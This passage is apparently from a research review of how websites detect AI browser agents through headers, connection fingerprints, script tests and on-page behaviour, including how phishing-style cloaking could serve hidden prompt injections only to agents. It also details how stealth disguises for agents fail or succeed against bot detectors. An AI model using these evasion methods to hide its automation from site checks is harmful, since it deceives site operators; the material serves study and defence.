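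Krumnow and colleagues built a detector from the differences they found and tried it on four computers, where it identified OpenWPM every time. Some signs were less reliable, since roughly 200 of some 4,000 graphics-related differences also appeared in browsers without OpenWPM. A site that treated every visitor on a virtual machine as a bot would also make mistakes, because people sometimes work on virtual machines.

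These tests are most useful against agents that run in the cloud. An agent that operates a consumer browser on its user's laptop has a real screen, an ordinary set of fonts and often a graphics card, so a script may find nothing unusual.

### Graphics, audio and fonts

A script can also tell the browser to produce something, then examine the result. In canvas fingerprinting, the browser draws a picture whose pixels depend on the computer's graphics hardware, drivers and fonts. WebGL, the browser's 3D graphics interface, can supply the names of the graphics vendor and renderer. Some scripts generate a sound without playing it and examine the signal, and others work out which fonts the computer has.

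A few results point to automation by themselves. For example, early headless Chrome could give its renderer as "Mesa OffScreen". Most results are ambiguous until compared with those from known devices. Vastel and colleagues describe an earlier project by Bursztein and colleagues in which visitors' devices drew shapes that should look alike on all devices of the same class. A mismatch exposed emulated or disguised devices used to post fake app reviews.

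Three of the four commercial scripts collected a canvas result, two collected fonts and one collected an audio fingerprint. None of the scripts evaluated these results in the browser. The companies may have evaluated them on their own servers, for example by comparing them with the device named in the headers, but someone who reads only the scripts cannot tell.

Even an ordinary-looking browser fingerprint can identify an automated visitor if it recurs too often. *PhishParrot* (2025), a study of phishing sites that hide from investigators, describes an evaluation of 23 security crawlers which found, among other weaknesses, that their browser fingerprints varied too little. A phishing site's operator could learn those fingerprints in advance and show the crawlers a harmless page. Cloud agents started from the same template would probably have the same weakness.

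### Why patching a property can create a new artefact

A developer may try to patch a property that reveals automation by running a script before the page's own scripts and replacing the original value or function. But the replacement exists in the same JavaScript environment as the detector, and JavaScript lets a script inspect functions as well as call them, so the detector can examine the replacement too.

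The simplest check converts a function to text. If the function is built into the browser, the text contains the words "native code", but if it is a replacement written in JavaScript, the text is normally the replacement's source code. A replacement may therefore fail this check even if it returns an ordinary value.

OpenWPM's recording feature replaces built-in functions with versions that log each call, so that researchers can see what a site's scripts do. Krumnow and colleagues found that switching it on added about 250 differences to the browser. Besides the text check, a script could cause an error inside a replaced function and find the recorder's functions among the calls listed in the error report. The recorder also moved some properties to a different level of the browser's object hierarchy. Its developers built it to record activity, but a disguise that replaces functions from within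 the page can leave the same kinds of trace.

A page can also create a new frame, a small page within the page, which has its own copies of the built-in functions. Krumnow and colleagues found that a script could reach these copies before OpenWPM replaced them.

One of the commercial scripts that Vastel and colleagues studied tested a function's behaviour as well as its text. It checked specific pixels in a canvas to see whether the function for reading them had been replaced. A patch that alters the picture to hide the graphics hardware can fail this test even if its text looks right. *Web Runner 2049* (Amin Azad and colleagues, 2020) analysed 15 popular anti-bot services and found checks for disguised browsers.

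A developer can patch the inspection function too, but a detector can then examine that patch as well. To go unnoticed, a patch has to match the original's text, errors, place in the hierarchy, results and perhaps speed. This may be one reason Crawl4AI's stealth mode, which overrides several browser properties, failed two tests that the plain version passed.

Patches sometimes work. Krumnow and colleagues built a hardened version of OpenWPM that hid every sign on their list when the browser ran with a normal window. They did not attempt the same for headless mode because it lacked too much functionality. Vastel and colleagues sent seven crawlers with different disguises to 40 websites and concluded that someone who knew which properties a detector collected could evade it with little effort. An agent's developer rarely knows this for every site the agent might visit, and detector companies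 can change their tests at any time.

A browser vendor can build new behaviour into the browser itself, which leaves no replaced function for a script to find. Google did this when it changed Chrome's engine in 2025.

### Loading different content after the tests

A cloaking site can put these tests in a harmless first page and replace that page's content after they run. The replacement can already be in the script, or the server can send it after receiving the results.

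Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another trusted service to steal passwords, have worked this way for years. They show a harmless page to the security crawlers that would report them, and the fake sign-in page to people. Zychlinski presents agent-targeted cloaking as an extension of this practice. The attacker only has to switch who sees which page, so that people see the harmless one.

In *CrawlPhish*, Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021) measured script-based cloaking on 112,005 phishing sites collected in 2018 and 2019. Normally a browser runs only the parts of a script whose conditions are met. Their software forced every part to run, took screenshots and compared them with the page's original appearance. If a blank page turned into a sign-in form, the site was cloaked. On 4,000 hand-labelled sites, the software missed 1.75% of the cloaked sites and wrongly flagged 1.45% of the others.

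Zhang and colleagues found cloaking by script on 35,067 sites, or 31.3% of those they studied. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. Some sites waited for the visitor to move the mouse, click a button or complete a fake CAPTCHA. Others delayed the fake page or showed it only at random. About 23% of the cloaked sites used what the researchers class as fingerprinting, but these tests were basic. They checked whether the browser accepted cookies, which page the visitor had come from, and which User-Agent the browser reported to scripts. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers deliver hidden content by script, but weaker evidence of how they would use elaborate tests of graphics or patched functions.

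The researchers also built 150 artificial phishing sites to test whether cloaking worked. Techniques from all three categories (interaction, bot behaviour and fingerprinting) got past the phishing detection in Chrome, Edge and other major browsers. In a separate user study, the techniques generally did not deter people.

Attackers don't need to write this code themselves, because they can use phishing kits. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) describes phishers' use of these ready-made websites, which have evasion techniques built in. *PhishParrot* cites an analysis that found some form of cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 kits (96.5%). This figure counts kits instead of live sites and is not limited to cloaking by script, so it cannot be compared directly with the 33.7%.

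Commercial bot detectors already let the server decide how to treat a visitor. The Distil script that Jonker and colleagues analysed sent fingerprints and test results to the server, which could insert new code into the page if it identified a bot. In their test, the server added a CAPTCHA, but the same method could deliver a false price or a prompt injection. This would be harder to investigate than the phishing sites whose hidden content was already in the code they sent, because forcing a script to run every branch cannot reveal text that the server has never sent.

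Phishers want to reach people, so they can hide from all automated browsers, but an attacker who wants to reach AI agents must tell them apart from security crawlers, which are often automated browsers too. A site that showed its malicious page to every visitor with `navigator.webdriver` set to true would also show it to some of the investigators looking for it. A careful attacker would need further evidence, such as known crawler addresses or the visitor's behaviour on the page.

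### How many websites test for automation

The crawl by Gundelach and colleagues in early 2026, which included the header experiment, also recorded what the sites' scripts tried to read. The researchers compiled 132 properties that can help detect automation. Some of these also have ordinary uses, so the researchers separated out 28 whose only legitimate use, in their judgement, is to detect automation. These include `navigator.webdriver` and many of the objects that automation tools leave behind. Where an object did not exist in their own browser, they planted a decoy that logged any attempt to read it but otherwise appeared absent.

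Of the 7,944 sites with usable data, 2,730 (34%) had scripts that read `navigator.webdriver`, and 3,649 (46%) had scripts that read at least one of the 28 properties. The researchers grouped the properties by the tool or interface they reveal.

| What the properties reveal | Sites that read at least one (%) |
|---|---|
| WebDriver interface | 43 |
| PhantomJS | 32 |
| NightmareJS | 31 |
| WebDriver protocol | 29 |
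| Selenium | 28 |
| Chrome's developer-tools connection | 21 |
| Awesomium | 20 |
| ChromeDriver | 8 |

Nearly a third of sites still test for PhantomJS, whose development ended years ago, and about as many test for NightmareJS, which is also discontinued. Gundelach and colleagues infer that the companies behind the scripts keep adding checks and rarely remove old ones. Because these old tests persist, the overall figure is a poor guide to how well sites can detect current AI agents.

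Many of the tests come from a few specialised companies. Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot test, was the sixth most common third-party script in the sample, appearing on 794 sites. Google's reCAPTCHA was seventeenth, on 398 sites. To see how such scripts work, the researchers looked at sites that had blocked even browsers with a visible window. They tracked eight kinds of fingerprinting: canvas, audio, WebGL, speech, fonts, screen dimensions, permissions and plugins.

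| Company | Blocked sites examined | Automation artefacts tested | Kinds of fingerprinting used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 303 | 13 | 8 of 8 |
| DataDome | 41 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| PerimeterX/HUMAN | 13 | 7 | 8 of 8 |

Each company's script combined both approaches in a single run. The artefact tests quickly catch tools that don't try to hide, and the fingerprints give the company data to analyse when those tests find nothing. Because these sites had blocked the browser, some of the scripts probably ran on a challenge page rather than alongside the site's normal content.

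The overall counts are probably too low. The crawl covered only home pages and could not observe tests run on servers. The researchers' recording method also replaced built-in functions, so a sophisticated script could have detected it and behaved differently. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) compared automated visits with ten weeks of browsing by 30 people on 3,000 popular websites. The automated visits missed 45% of the sites where people encountered fingerprinting, mainly because some scripts ran only after a sign-in or a particular action, or because the site had detected the crawler. That study measured fingerprinting in general, so its 45% figure cannot be used to correct the counts of automation tests.

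Counting every script that reads `navigator.webdriver` as a bot detector can also overcount, because some scripts read every property of `navigator` to build a general fingerprint. Krumnow and colleagues identified such scripts by adding properties with random names to their browser, since no script would look for those names on purpose.

### Earlier counts

Researchers have counted these tests since at least 2018. In *VisibleV8*, Jueckstock and Kapravelos (2019) modified Chrome's JavaScript engine to log what scripts did and found 46 automation artefacts that sites tested for. Their result cannot be combined with those of the other studies into a simple trend.

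| Study | Sites visited | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonker and colleagues | Top 1 million | Home pages with scripts whose code contained known detection patterns | 12.8% |
| Jueckstock and Kapravelos | Top 50,000 | Sites whose scripts read any of 46 artefacts | 29% |
| Vastel and colleagues | Top 10,000 | Sites that blocked an obvious crawler | 2.9%, of which 32% used fingerprinting |
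| Krumnow and colleagues | Top 100,000 | Sites with scripts that tested for Selenium or OpenWPM | 14% on front pages, 19% with subpages |
| Gundelach and colleagues | Top 10,000 | Home pages whose scripts read any of 28 properties | 46% |

Jonker and colleagues searched the text of scripts, which can miss code that a script generates while running. Jueckstock and Kapravelos recorded what scripts did, which catches such code but misses any that does not run during the visit. Krumnow and colleagues combined the two methods but looked for fewer properties. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a test. Nearly 94% of the detection scripts that Jonker and colleagues found contained a check for PhantomJS, and often nothing more. Detection may well have spread since 2018, but these figures cannot show by how much.

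### What sites do with the results

A site that tests for automation may not treat automated visitors differently. Gundelach and colleagues note that a site may read `navigator.webdriver` only to collect statistics. Far fewer sites blocked their browsers than tested for automation, and header checks caused many of the blocks instead.

Advertising accounts for much of the testing. Advertisers don't want to pay for views by bots, so the companies that deliver or measure advertisements check whether the viewer is one. Krumnow and colleagues counted 21,325 cases of a site loading a detection script from another company's domain, most commonly for advertising, and 3,867 scripts served from the site's own domain. APNIC's *Monitoring JavaScript with VisibleV8* (2020) reports that over 73% of the detection activity in the VisibleV8 study came from third-party frames embedded in pages. Browsers normally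 prevent such a frame from changing the page around it, so most of this activity could not have altered the site's own text directly.

Scripts on a site's own domain are more likely to affect what a visitor gets. Krumnow and colleagues traced many of them to Akamai, Incapsula and Cloudflare, which all sell bot detection to site operators.

Jonker and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what sites do. They randomly selected 108 sites with detection scripts, visited each once by hand and five times with each of two automated browsers, then compared screenshots. On 29 sites, they attributed a visible difference to bot detection. Fifteen sites showed fewer advertisements, ten withheld the main page or displayed an error, and four failed to load videos. Two sites showed CAPTCHAs, and another two were missing page elements. Some sites showed more than one effect. Because the comparison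 was visual, it could easily have missed a changed price or an extra sentence, and it could not have revealed instructions hidden in a page's code.

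## Contradictions between signals and how a site decides

A site can compare headers, connection details and script results with each other as well as judge them individually. A consistency check compares two signals to test whether one real device could produce both. It can detect an impossible combination even when each signal looks ordinary.

These checks favour the site because its operator only has to find one contradiction. A developer who disguises an agent has to make every signal agree with all the others, usually without knowing which ones the site compares.

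### A Windows header from a Linux computer

Tor Browser, a privacy-focused version of Firefox, produced a contradiction of this kind for years. *Mismatch between header useragent and navigator.userAgent*, a user's bug report to the Tor Project, describes a copy running on Linux. The browser's User-Agent header contained `Windows NT 10.0`, but `navigator.userAgent`, which normally holds the same text, returned `X11; Linux x86_64` to scripts.

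A site can check whether a browser reports the same operating system in its User-Agent header and in JavaScript. The server saves the header when the request arrives, a script on the page reads `navigator.userAgent` and sends it back, and the server compares the two. Neither Windows nor Linux is suspicious by itself, since people use both, but an unmodified Firefox reports the same system in both places, so a mismatch suggests that one value was changed.

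Tor Project's *New Alpha Release* (September 2024) explains why the developers changed only the header. The change hid the operating system from websites when a user had switched JavaScript off, and from anyone watching unencrypted traffic. The developers left the script value alone so that websites would keep working. The mismatch broke websites anyway, "seemingly due to bot-detection scripts", so the developers added a setting to turn the header change off. In the April 2025 forum thread *Sam Bent* (bitsondatadev, 2025), the Tor Project says that the header and the script value now agree. Both give one of four general platforms: Windows, macOS, Linux or Android.

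The visitors whose pages broke were people using a privacy tool. A contradiction shows that something has altered the browser or its traffic, but it does not show that software is controlling the browser.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a site compares 30 attributes, and that a disguise gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is

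0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so the disguise passes only 21% of the time. If each attribute were right 99% of the time, it would pass 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to get each attribute right about 99.8% of the time.

Real attributes are not independent. A developer who copies a complete set of values from one real laptop will tend to get many of them right or wrong together, so a carefully copied profile should do better than the simple calculation suggests. In the extreme case, where all 30 are always right or wrong as a group, the disguise would pass 95% of the time instead of 21%.

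But dependence between attributes also makes consistency checks possible. On a real phone, the model determines the screen size, touch support and graphics hardware, so a developer who changes the reported model has to change the rest to match. Thirty attributes form 435 pairs, but many of those pairs are unrelated, and the site benefits only from the ones its developers thought to compare.

### Connection fingerprints

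Some of the most useful comparisons are between the headers and the connection fingerprint. JA3, which dates from 2017, is the older of the two common methods for condensing the Client Hello, the message that opens an encrypted connection. It takes the protocol version, encryption methods, extensions and elliptic-curve settings from the message, in the order the client sent them, and turns them into a short code.

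JA3's dependence on order became a problem when Chrome started shuffling its TLS extensions, because one copy of the browser could then produce many JA3 codes. ntop's *Is JA4 Now Obsolete?* calls JA3 obsolete for this reason. Its successor, JA4, is one of a set of methods that APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes. JA4 sorts the extensions first, so shuffling them makes no difference. It also records which protocols the client offers for the page request, such as HTTP/2, which JA3 did not do, according to Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence*.

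Part of a JA4 code is readable. Most of the agent connections Kang and colleagues recorded had codes beginning `t13d1516h2`. This prefix means version 1.3 of the encryption protocol over TCP (the standard transport protocol), a named domain, 15 encryption methods, 16 extensions and an offer of HTTP/2.

The HTTP/2 fingerprint comes from Shuster (2017), in *Passive Fingerprinting Of HTTP2 Clients*. It combines four things that a client sends as it starts using the protocol:

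- its connection settings
- the amount of data it will accept before the server has to pause
- the priorities it gives to different requests
- the order of the four fields that carry the method, scheme, domain and path of a request.

*Passive Fingerprinting of HTTP/2 Clients* (Black Hat, 2017) reports that Shuster's team extracted fingerprints for over 40,000 different User-Agents from more than 10 million connections.

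A server can compare either fingerprint with the browser named in the headers. This usually exposes a Python script that uses Chrome's User-Agent, and it can also expose a real browser whose User-Agent names the wrong device. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* describes a client whose User-Agent names Chrome on an iPhone but whose handshake comes from a different library. Chrome on iPhones has generally used Apple's networking code, so desktop Chrome with an iPhone's User-Agent would send its normal handshake, which doesn't match the one Chrome sends from an iPhone.

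The comparison works only if the operator knows what each browser normally sends, and that varies. Fayolle and colleagues found that a single tool could produce several JA4 codes, depending on the transport protocol and whether it was resuming an earlier session. Two versions of Firefox had different codes because the newer one had an extra extension. For agents that had the same codes as human visitors on the same computers, the comparison showed no contradiction.

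ChatGPT's cloud agent, which ran in Chromium, was easier to recognise. It offered 28 encryption methods and only 12 extensions, and no other tool in the study had the same code. None of the stealth modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested changed the connection fingerprint much.

### Contradictions in six AI agents

Kang and colleagues sent each of six agents through seven test pages 30 times. AutoGen showed the clearest contradiction. Its User-Agent most often named Microsoft Edge, while its Client Hints named `HeadlessChrome`. The two headers disagreed in 93% of its requests, and a server could detect the mismatch on the first request.

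Skyvern's contradiction appeared in 13% of its connections, where the four HTTP/2 request fields arrived in an order that no other agent used. Kang and colleagues infer that a program separate from Skyvern's browser was sending some of the requests. A developer who disguised the browser perfectly could still overlook a helper program like this.

Browser Use's Sec-Fetch headers broke the researchers' rules in 89% of its requests. For example, the researchers count a request for an embedded image with `Sec-Fetch-Site: none` as impossible, because `none` means that no page caused the request, as when somebody types an address, and an embedded image always belongs to a page. The other five agents never broke these rules.

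However, one of the researchers' rules is too strict. It counts a page load as a violation if the header marking a user's action is missing, but browsers also omit that header when a script starts the load. Some of the 89% may therefore be combinations that a real browser can produce. The figure still distinguished Browser Use in this experiment, but a site that copied the rule could flag ordinary visitors.

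The agents' unstable header order may come from the test server, not from the agents. The server was written in Go, whose standard web library does not preserve the order of headers. If the logging software read the headers from that library, it would have recorded a nearly random order for any visitor. ChatGPT's agent appeared to use 209 different orders in 210 page loads, but Kang and colleagues give no comparable count for human visitors.

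Kang et al. and Fayolle et al. also tested their classifiers on one kind of evidence at a time. The table shows how often each classifier was right. The two columns cover different visitors, so they cannot be compared.

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues (%) | Kang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IP address information | 59.6 | – |
| Connection fingerprint | 45.4 | 76.7 |
| Headers | – | 82.0 |
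| Timing of requests | – | 85.7 |
| Browser properties, including headers | 93.1 | – |
| Behaviour on the page | – | 100 |
| Everything combined | 99.3 | 100 |

The perfect score depended on behaviour, and behaviour alone was enough to achieve it. The classifier never correctly identified Gemini's agent when it used only the connection or only the headers, because Claude's and ChatGPT's agents looked almost the same on the network.

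The test was also small and tightly controlled. All 30 human participants used the researchers' laptop, so the "human" connection and headers all came from one machine. The researchers always trained the classifier on 29 runs of each agent and tested it on a thirtieth run of the same version, so it might do worse after an agent is updated. Kang and colleagues argue that it would take an agent a lot of effort to imitate a person on every layer at once, but left testing this to future work.

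### Rules learned from purchased bot traffic

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of bots whose operators were trying to avoid detection. The researchers bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic website traffic. Website owners use such services to inflate their audience and collect money for advertisements that nobody sees. The researchers gave each service its own secret address on a test site, so they knew that every visitor to that address was a bot. They recorded 507,080 requests between September and November 2023, so the data are now three years old.

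Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, assessed every request. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures the wrong way round.)

Many of the bots had altered their fingerprints, and the altered values often contradicted each other. iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions at the time, but the visitors that claimed to be iPhones reported 83. For one service that sold European traffic, 99.83% of visits came from IP addresses in a matching time zone, but only 56% of the browsers were set to such a time zone. Some contradictions appeared only over time. A browser that kept the same cookie, and was therefore probably the same device, reported different types of processor on different visits.

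Venugopalan and colleagues used the excess variety to find impossible pairs of values. They grouped related attributes, such as those describing the screen, and compared them in pairs. For each value of one attribute, they counted how many different values of the other appeared with it, then ranked the values by that count. A real iPhone always reports five touch points, but "iPhone" appeared with several different numbers, which put it at the top of the list. The researchers reviewed the list from the top and wrote rules for the impossible combinations, such as iPhones with 32 processor cores and Macs with ten touch points. They added other rules for values that changed between visits.

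The rules cut the number of requests DataDome missed by 48.11% and the number BotD missed by 44.95%. DataDome still missed about 23% of all requests, and BotD about 29%. Nearly all of the improvement came from contradictions within a single visit. The rules did almost as well when the researchers derived them from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest. But the remaining requests came from the same 20 services, so the test does not show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar bots.

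To find out how often the rules would flag humans by mistake, the researchers shared another address with students at their university. Of the 2,206 requests it received, 96.84% passed. The other 70 or so probably came from students experimenting with tools that change the User-Agent. At the same error rate, a site with a million human requests a day would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them.

Some of the rules also describe combinations that are unusual but possible. A person who travels from California to Singapore without resetting the computer's clock will have an IP address in one time zone and a browser set to another. Many people who use a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, will have the same mismatch. Every request from Tor Browser failed because of it. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, which does less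 harm when the suspicion is wrong.

The detectors had surprising gaps. For example, a bot that listed any common PDF plugin was almost certain to get past BotD. An attribute that contradicts the rest of a bot's disguise doesn't expose the bot if the site never checks that attribute or gives too much weight to another signal.

These bots made their task harder by posing as many different devices. An AI agent that runs in a real browser and changes only the headers that identify it as headless has fewer false values to keep consistent.

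### When a cloaker takes the risk

After finding a contradiction, a site's operator still has to choose how to respond. If an operator who cloaks a malicious page shows it to a person by mistake, that person may recognise the attack and report it, and the site may be blocklisted. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will therefore send the malicious page only to visitors who are very likely to be agents, so even an imperfect disguise can protect an agent by making the attacker less certain.

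Let *p* be the probability that the visitor is an agent, *G* the attacker's gain from reaching an agent, and *C* the cost of exposing the page to a person. On average, sending the malicious page gains *pG* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *G*

The left side is the odds that the visitor is an agent. Each piece of evidence changes these odds according to Bayes' rule:

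new odds = old odds × P(evidence | agent) / P(evidence | person)

As an illustration, suppose 5% of a site's visitors are agents, so the odds that a visitor is an agent start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The site then observes a combination of signals that an agent is 200 times as likely as a person to produce. Suppose also that exposing the page to a person harms the attacker 20 times as much as reaching an agent helps.

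| What the site has observed | Odds of an agent | Probability (%) | Page sent if the cost ratio is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.053 | 5 | Harmless |
| Evidence 200 times likelier from an agent | 10.5 | 91 | Harmless |
| A further contradiction, 10 times likelier from an agent | 105 | 99 | Malicious |

In the second row, the attacker is 91% sure that the visitor is an agent but withholds the attack, because the 9% chance of exposing it to a person outweighs the gain. One more contradiction would be enough for the attacker to go ahead. A developer who removes that contradiction protects the agent, even though the attacker is still 91% sure that it is one.

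A factor of 10 is realistic for this kind of evidence. In the study by Venugopalan and colleagues, 48.11% of the bot requests that DataDome missed broke at least one rule, compared with 3.16% of the students' requests. A request from one of those bots was therefore about 15 times as likely to break a rule as a request from a student. Passing every rule was weaker evidence, roughly halving the odds that the visitor was a bot.

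By the same calculation, a partial disguise will fail if half of a page's visitors are agents, perhaps because the attacker has promoted the page only in places that agents search. The odds that a visitor is an agent then start at 1, and the same evidence raises them to 200, ten times the threshold. The developer would have to remove much more of that evidence. A partial disguise is also less effective against an operator who loses little by mistaking a person for an agent. *TIME*'s pages for agents contain labelled advertisements, and a reader who received such a page by accident would probably be more puzzled than alarmed, so a publisher in that position can act on weak evidence.

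An attacker can only multiply the factors like this if each piece of evidence adds something new. When `HeadlessChrome` appears in both the User-Agent and the Client Hints, the two usually have the same cause, so counting both in full would make the attacker overconfident. An attacker can also wait for more evidence before choosing a page, so an agent that looks ambiguous at first may not stay safe for the whole visit.

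### Disguising people as security crawlers

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes Spartacus, a browser extension that protects people from cloaked phishing sites by altering their requests to look like a security crawler's. These sites hide their phishing content from such crawlers, so the extension's user doesn't see it either. This reverses the usual disguise, in which a crawler poses as an ordinary user.

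The phishing kits in the study commonly compared the visitor's IP address, hostname and User-Agent with lists of known crawlers, and a single match triggered an error page. The most common forbidden word in the User-Agent was "bot". Spartacus adds a forbidden word to the end of the browser's ordinary User-Agent and removes the Referer header.

From November 2020 to July 2021, the researchers visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses with an ordinary browser and with one running Spartacus. At 132,247 of them (82.3%), the Spartacus browser received a different page with no phishing content. In a smaller test on 4,905 sites, they changed one header at a time. Adding the extra word to the User-Agent was enough to avoid the phishing page on 4,028 sites, while removing the other header was enough on only 16.

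The attacker's costs explain why one word could have such an effect. A phisher can reach many potential victims, and almost none of them have "bot" in their User-Agent, so turning such visitors away loses very little. Letting in one real crawler can get the whole site blocked. The same concern applies to attacks on AI agents, if the attacker treats investigators as a third kind of visitor, with their own cost *I*:

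P(agent) × *G* > P(person) × *C* + P(investigator) × *I*

If *I* is large, the attacker will send the harmless page even when there is only a modest chance that the visitor is an investigator. A disguise of this kind therefore only has to raise enough doubt, even if the signals don't all agree.

Zhang and colleagues point out that phishers cannot easily respond to Spartacus. If they relax their checks to reach people who use it, they also let in more real crawlers. If they block only the exact User-Agents of known crawlers, a crawler could get through by changing its name slightly. A consistency check would work better, since a crawler's name combined with an ordinary browser's header order or connection fingerprint would expose the disguise. The researchers suggest that security companies could run Spartacus on their own crawlers, so that real crawlers and disguised users look the same.

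Of 60,848 legitimate websites, only 274 (0.45%) blocked a browser running the extension or showed it a different layout. That share may have changed since 2021. In the October 2026 sweep by Chen, Chen and Karray, 5.7% of popular sites refused a client with an unknown bot's name. That client was not a full browser, and its whole User-Agent was different, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But an agent that identified itself as a bot would probably lose access to more sites today than Spartacus users did.

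Whether the method works also depends on which visitors the site's operator wants to avoid. Zychlinski's proposed attack sends known security crawlers the harmless page, so looking like one of them could protect an agent. It would not help against a publisher that wants crawlers to read its advertisements. Zhang and colleagues tested only phishing sites aimed at people, so their 82.3% is not an estimate of how well the method would protect AI agents.

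### Random and shared fingerprints

Privacy tools offer two other ways to disguise an agent. A browser can keep changing its fingerprint, or it can share one with many other browsers. Both methods can stop advertisers from following a person between websites, but a cloaker is trying to work out whether the visitor is an AI agent.

Changing one attribute can stop a tracker from linking two visits to the same person, even if the other attributes stay the same. But the change may make it easier for a cloaker to work out whether the visitor is an agent. Venugopalan and colleagues use this difference between tracking and detecting agents to explain how bot detection and privacy tools can coexist.

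Brave, another privacy-focused browser, changes several attributes but keeps them plausible. On a desktop computer, for example, it reports an amount of memory that a real desktop could have. These values did not contradict each other within a visit, but Brave keeps cookies between visits, so the same cookie could appear with different amounts of memory. This broke the researchers' rules about changes over time. An agent that randomises its fingerprint would have to keep the new values consistent with each other and change them only when it starts a new session.

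Tor's developers chose a shared fingerprint, and a user in the Tor Project's *TB sends OS info in user agent header* quotes their principle that "all Tor users should have the exact same fingerprint". The browser falls short of this because it now openly reports one of four platforms, though scripts could often detect the platform anyway. A participant in the forum thread about the change warned that Linux users who switched the Windows header back on would stand out as the only Linux users of Tor claiming to run Windows.

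When members of a group share a fingerprint, a site can still recognise the group, even if it cannot tell which member is visiting. Venugopalan and colleagues found that DataDome classified every request from Tor Browser as a bot. This does not defeat Tor's purpose, because its users mainly want to be indistinguishable from one another. But looking like other AI agents does not protect an agent from a cloaker that targets all of them.

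How strongly a fingerprint indicates an agent depends on how common it is among agents compared with people. If half of all agents have a fingerprint and only one person in 10,000 does, observing it multiplies the odds that a visitor is an agent by 5,000. If a tenth of agents and a tenth of people have it, the odds do not change. To blend in, an agent therefore needs a fingerprint shared by a group that consists largely of people.

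At present, many agents have fingerprints much like those of other copies of the same agent. Zychlinski observes that agents' fingerprints tend to be much more uniform than people's. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and reported 13 processor cores, while Skyvern reported 32. The cloud version of Browser Use reported anything from 2 to 64 cores, but the classifier still recognised it from its other properties.

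Adding disguises often made agents easier to detect. When queried about the browser's notification permission, Crawl4AI's stealth mode returned "default", which is not a standard answer to that query. The ordinary cloud version of Browser Use mostly connected through home internet addresses, but 98% of its stealth mode's visits came from addresses that a reputation service attributed to data centres. The stealth mode also failed Google's reCAPTCHA, which the ordinary version had passed.

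The two agents that got past every protection in the study, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both used an ordinary copy of Chrome on the researchers' own computers. Claude for Chrome is an extension that works inside the user's own browser, so it has the user's real IP address, connection fingerprint and often cookies. Its developers have little to falsify, so there is little that can contradict the other signals. Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish both agents from people by their browser properties. But all the local visits, human and automated, came from two Linux laptops, and distinguishing agents from people would be harder among the much greater variety of computers that visit a real website.

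## What behaviour on the page reveals about AI agents

Script fingerprinting checks a browser for unusual properties. It finds little when an agent works inside its user's own copy of Chrome, because that browser is ordinary.

Cloud agents are easier to recognise, because their machines often have traits that are rare on people's computers. FP-Agent, a May 2026 study by Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq, found that ChatGPT's agent always reported a single font, Calibri, whether its stated operating system was Linux or macOS. The study also found that Manus, another commercial agent, reported no fonts, a clock set to universal time and support for ten simultaneous touches, and that 97% of its visits had the same browser fingerprint.

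IP addresses separate the two groups less reliably. Fayolle and colleagues found that Skyvern's cloud service reached their test sites through 34 networks, and only about 1% of its addresses belonged to hosting companies.

To look ordinary, a local agent also has to leave the browser unmodified. When Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq ran Skyvern on a Mac in California, it reported a New York time zone and the wrong screen size. The other agents on that Mac reported the true values, so these changes made Skyvern easier to pick out.

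Even if the browser looks normal, a site can observe how the visitor uses it. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in typing, scrolling, pointing and timing that distinguishes one kind of visitor from another.

### Seven agents and 56 students

FP-Agent tested seven AI agents on a website built for the study, with three tasks: booking a flight, adding three cheap keyboards to a shopping cart, and posting a summary of a forum discussion. OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet browser, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern ran on the researchers' own computers, while ChatGPT's agent and Manus ran in the cloud. Each agent completed about 1,000 trials, and 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

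Scripts on the site recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained classifiers on this data to identify each visitor as a particular agent or as a person. They also repeated the test with one task left out of the training data, to see how well the classifiers worked on a new task.

| Features used | F1 score, all tasks in training | Lowest F1 score on a new task |
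|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier labelled all of those visits as Atlas, which the researchers had tested only on Macs.

No student shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but the students had brought their own machines, so the classifier was to some extent separating the researchers' computers from the students'. If a student installed Claude's extension on their laptop, the agent's browser features would be nearly the same as the student's. The score of 0.82 therefore probably overstates how well these features would work on a real website.

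### Typing, pointing and scrolling

The agents entered text in very different ways, and none of them typed like a person.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys (ms) | Average time a key was held (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Typed | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and inserted the rest at once | 9.5 | 11 |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 | 10 |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 53 |
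| Claude | Filled the field in one step, but typed when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT's agent | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut | – | 67 |
| Comet | Pasted by software command, after a selection shortcut on Windows | – | 3 |
| Atlas | Pasted by software command | – | – |

The agents that typed were much faster and much more regular than people. Manus held each key for about 53 milliseconds, as a quick typist might, but the standard deviation was only half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for people. People also often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

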